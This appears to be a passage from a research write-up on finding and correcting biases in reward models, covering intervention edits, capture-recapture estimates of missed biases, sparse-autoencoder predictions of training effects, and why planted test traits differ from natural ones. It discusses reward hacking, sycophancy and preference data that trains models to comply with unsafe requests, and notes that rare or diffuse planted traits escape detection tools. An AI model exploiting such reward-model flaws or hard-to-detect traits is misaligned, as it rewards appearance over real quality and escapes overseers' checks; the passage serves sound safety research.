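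Passing both edits doesn't identify the exact cause. One problem in the study is to solve 2v − 24 + 26 = 0, where the correct answer is −1. One response works through several steps and gets 24, and the other just answers 4. RM-Mistral-7B scored them 4.8 and 2.4, respectively. The explainer proposed that the model rewards step-by-step solutions, restating the equation, and simplifying each step before the next. All three features passed both edits. This is useful evidence that the model rewards visible working even when the answer is wrong, but the features overlap so much that the edits can't show which ones matter.

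Some edits also change more than the feature named in the explanation. For the prompt "Why can cattle fly?", the explanation was that the reward model prefers a direct answer before any context. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" before a muddled response that mentioned cattle having wings, and the score rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The reward model may have been responding to the clear correction rather than its position.

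To find biases instead of ordinary preferences, He and colleagues added human judgement as a second substitute for a planted answer. An explanation counted as a potential bias only if it passed both edit tests and came from a pair on which people disagreed with the reward model. From 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, they found six such biases, including padding, polished language and needlessly precise statements of confidence. Human disagreement suggests that the reward model made a mistake on that pair, but it doesn't show that the named feature caused the mistake.

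They then trained the reward models to resist these biases. RM-Mistral-7B's score on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the score to 76.2%, so only about 2.5 points of the gain can be attributed to the explanations. On a second test of bias, the targeted data accounted for most of the improvement.

### Why missed findings are harder to count

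An intervention test can measure how many of a tool's reported preferences fail, but not how many real preferences the tool missed. Suppose a tool reports 20 preferences and 15 pass the test. The tool has found 75% of the reward model's real preferences if there are 20 in total, but only 5% if there are 300, and the test result is the same either way. The success rates for RewardExplainer have this limitation, because they measure only how many proposed explanations pass.

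Comparing two unrelated tools would give a rough estimate of the total number of biases. If one tool finds 10 confirmed biases, another finds 12, and three of these are the same, there may be about 10 × 12 / 3 = 40. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that a bias found by one tool is no more likely than any other bias to be found by the second. Obvious biases are easier for any tool to find, so the estimate would probably be too low.

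Another option is to predict the effect of training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) examined the preference dataset Dolci before training a language model on it directly, without a reward model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find groups of features that were more common in the preferred responses, and predicted that the trained model would show more of them.

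Predictions for the dataset as a whole explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed, and predictions for particular kinds of prompt explained 58%. The analysis also suggested that the data would train the model to comply with unsafe requests, and the trained model did score lower on a safety test. This kind of check can reveal large changes that the analysis failed to predict, but only for concepts that the autoencoder represents.

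### How planted biases differ from those in working models

Researchers tend to plant a feature that fits in a short phrase and is easy to detect, such as lists or submarines. Some biases in working models are also easy to describe and detect. For example, the penalty for "I'm not entirely sure" was large, and linear classifiers could separate hedged from direct answers well in all five reward models, perfectly in two. Planted tests should be good preparation for finding such a bias.

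Other biases are harder to describe. The style bias has no short description, and its definition depends on how probable a text is under ten language models. Sycophancy depends on how a user's claim relates to the truth, not on any feature of the response alone. Even a simple feature can have a complicated effect. For example, Skywork-V2-8B rewarded triple spaces on some topics and penalised them on others. A scoring rule that looks for one phrase suits the list bonus much better than it suits any of these.

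Planted traits are also more common in the training data than natural ones. Bhalla and colleagues planted traits in 5% of prompts to test ways of preventing a model from learning them. The patterns they found in the original dataset often came from groups of prompts that made up only about 0.1% of it. A random sample of 50 pairs has a 92% chance of including at least one relevant example when 5% of pairs are relevant, and a 5% chance when 0.1% are.

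How widely a trait is spread through a response also matters. One planted trait was a habit of mentioning goblins, while others, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, affected the tone of the whole response. Removing individual tokens from the training data was less reliable against the broad traits than the other methods were. The experiment tested prevention rather than interpretation, but an interpretation tool that looks for telltale words would probably also struggle with broad traits.

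A recovery rate from planted tests therefore applies only to biases that resemble the planted ones. Suppose a tool finds 80% of common, easily described biases and 10% of rare or diffuse ones. If a working reward model has five of the first kind and 20 of the second, the tool will find about six of the 25, or 24%. Nobody knows the real proportions of the two kinds, and published lists of biases are a poor guide because they contain only biases that someone has found and described.
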